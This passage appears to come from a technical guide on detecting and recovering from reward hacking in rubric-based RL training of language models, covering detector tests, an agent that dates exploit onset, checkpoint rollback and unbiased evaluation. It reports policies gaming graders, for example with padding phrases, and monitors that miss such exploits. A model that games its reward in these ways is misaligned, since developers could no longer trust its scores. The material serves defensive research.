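Training a detector doesn't reliably fix these problems. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on five of six sources at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its ranking improved on five of the sources, but on the other the share of correctly ranked pairs dropped from 86.9% to 72.9%. A team should therefore test any detector on labelled examples from its own task. The transcript format also matters, since deleting the policy's reasoning helped the small detector but made Qwen 3.5 Flash worse.

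A detector that judges one response at a time can miss a change of style that only shows up across checkpoints. The log-reading agent in the onset table above instead compares early and late steps. It is a language model with access to the prompts, responses, training scores and rubrics, and it has tools for sampling rollouts from any step, searching the text and running calculations. It then proposes a possible exploit, measures how common that exploit is at several points, and narrows down the step where it began to spread.

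The best version of the agent missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read the reasoning at 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six. However, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested the agent only on runs that contained reward hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also read finished logs, including late steps where the exploit had become obvious, which a team would not yet have during training.

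The agent was better at finding when the exploit began than at naming it. It described the closing phrases as padding for length, for example. A person should confirm the diagnosis, and can follow the same method by hand:

1. Compare high-reward responses from early and late checkpoints, and write down what has changed.
2. Count how often that feature appears at five or six widely spaced checkpoints.
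3. Look more closely at the interval where the count rises.
4. Check that the feature was rare before the rise, and that it stayed common and well rewarded afterwards.

Skipping the middle checkpoints leads to bad estimates of when an exploit began. In a trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the exploit to step 631, although it had begun around step 116. People seem able to judge consistently whether responses contain an exploit. Five of the paper's authors independently rated 120 responses for the planted exploits, without knowing which step each came from, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. But unlike a team investigating its own run, they knew which exploit to look for.

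### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The obvious checkpoint to return to is the one with the highest reference score, which under EvalStop's rule is usually the one from $k$ evaluations before the stop. That checkpoint may already use the exploit, because an exploit can spread on a minority of prompts while the average score is still rising. If the team has found the exploit, it can count occurrences in the saved rollouts and return to a checkpoint from before the count began to rise. This requires keeping the regular checkpoints, not just the few with the best scores.

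Resuming with the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit. rlwatch's advice is to read the completions, identify the exploit, and then repair the reward function or add a check that rejects the bad pattern. The team should keep comparing the resumed run with the original starting model, because recalibrating the alarms on the restored checkpoint would include any earlier drift in the baseline.

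### Why the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test

When a team picks the checkpoint with the best reference score, that score overstates the checkpoint's true pass rate on average. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 50%, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 55.4%. In practice, the checkpoints answer the same prompts, so they share part of the error. If they share half of the variance, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, the unshared error in each score is about 2.5 points, and the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. Under the same assumption, the best score among 400 checkpoints from 20 runs will be about 7 points too high on average.

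Repeated selection can also favour checkpoints that benefit from flaws in the held-out grader. Training never pushes the policy towards those flaws directly, but the highest-scoring of many checkpoints is more likely to be one whose outputs the grader overrates. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that metrics used for early stopping come under optimisation pressure themselves. Choosing among ten checkpoints applies little pressure compared with hundreds of gradient updates, but the pressure adds up when a team uses the same evaluation set to choose the reward, the learning rate and the stopping point of every run.

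The remedy is to split the held-out prompts before training. The team uses one part to monitor training, set limits and choose the checkpoint, and leaves the other part alone until it has made those choices. Research on detectors follows the same principle. Kaplan picked two traits for closer study because they had shifted most in a first experiment, then wrote new questions to measure them. Quan and colleagues kept their test source out of training, threshold selection and checkpoint selection.

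The final set needs about 385 prompts to estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Where possible, a different grader should score it, ideally people, because new prompts can't correct a flaw in the grader used to choose the checkpoint. The team should also run the starting model on the same prompts to measure the improvement with paired results. If the result is disappointing and the team picks another checkpoint, those prompts have become part of the selection, and an unbiased estimate for the new checkpoint will need new prompts.
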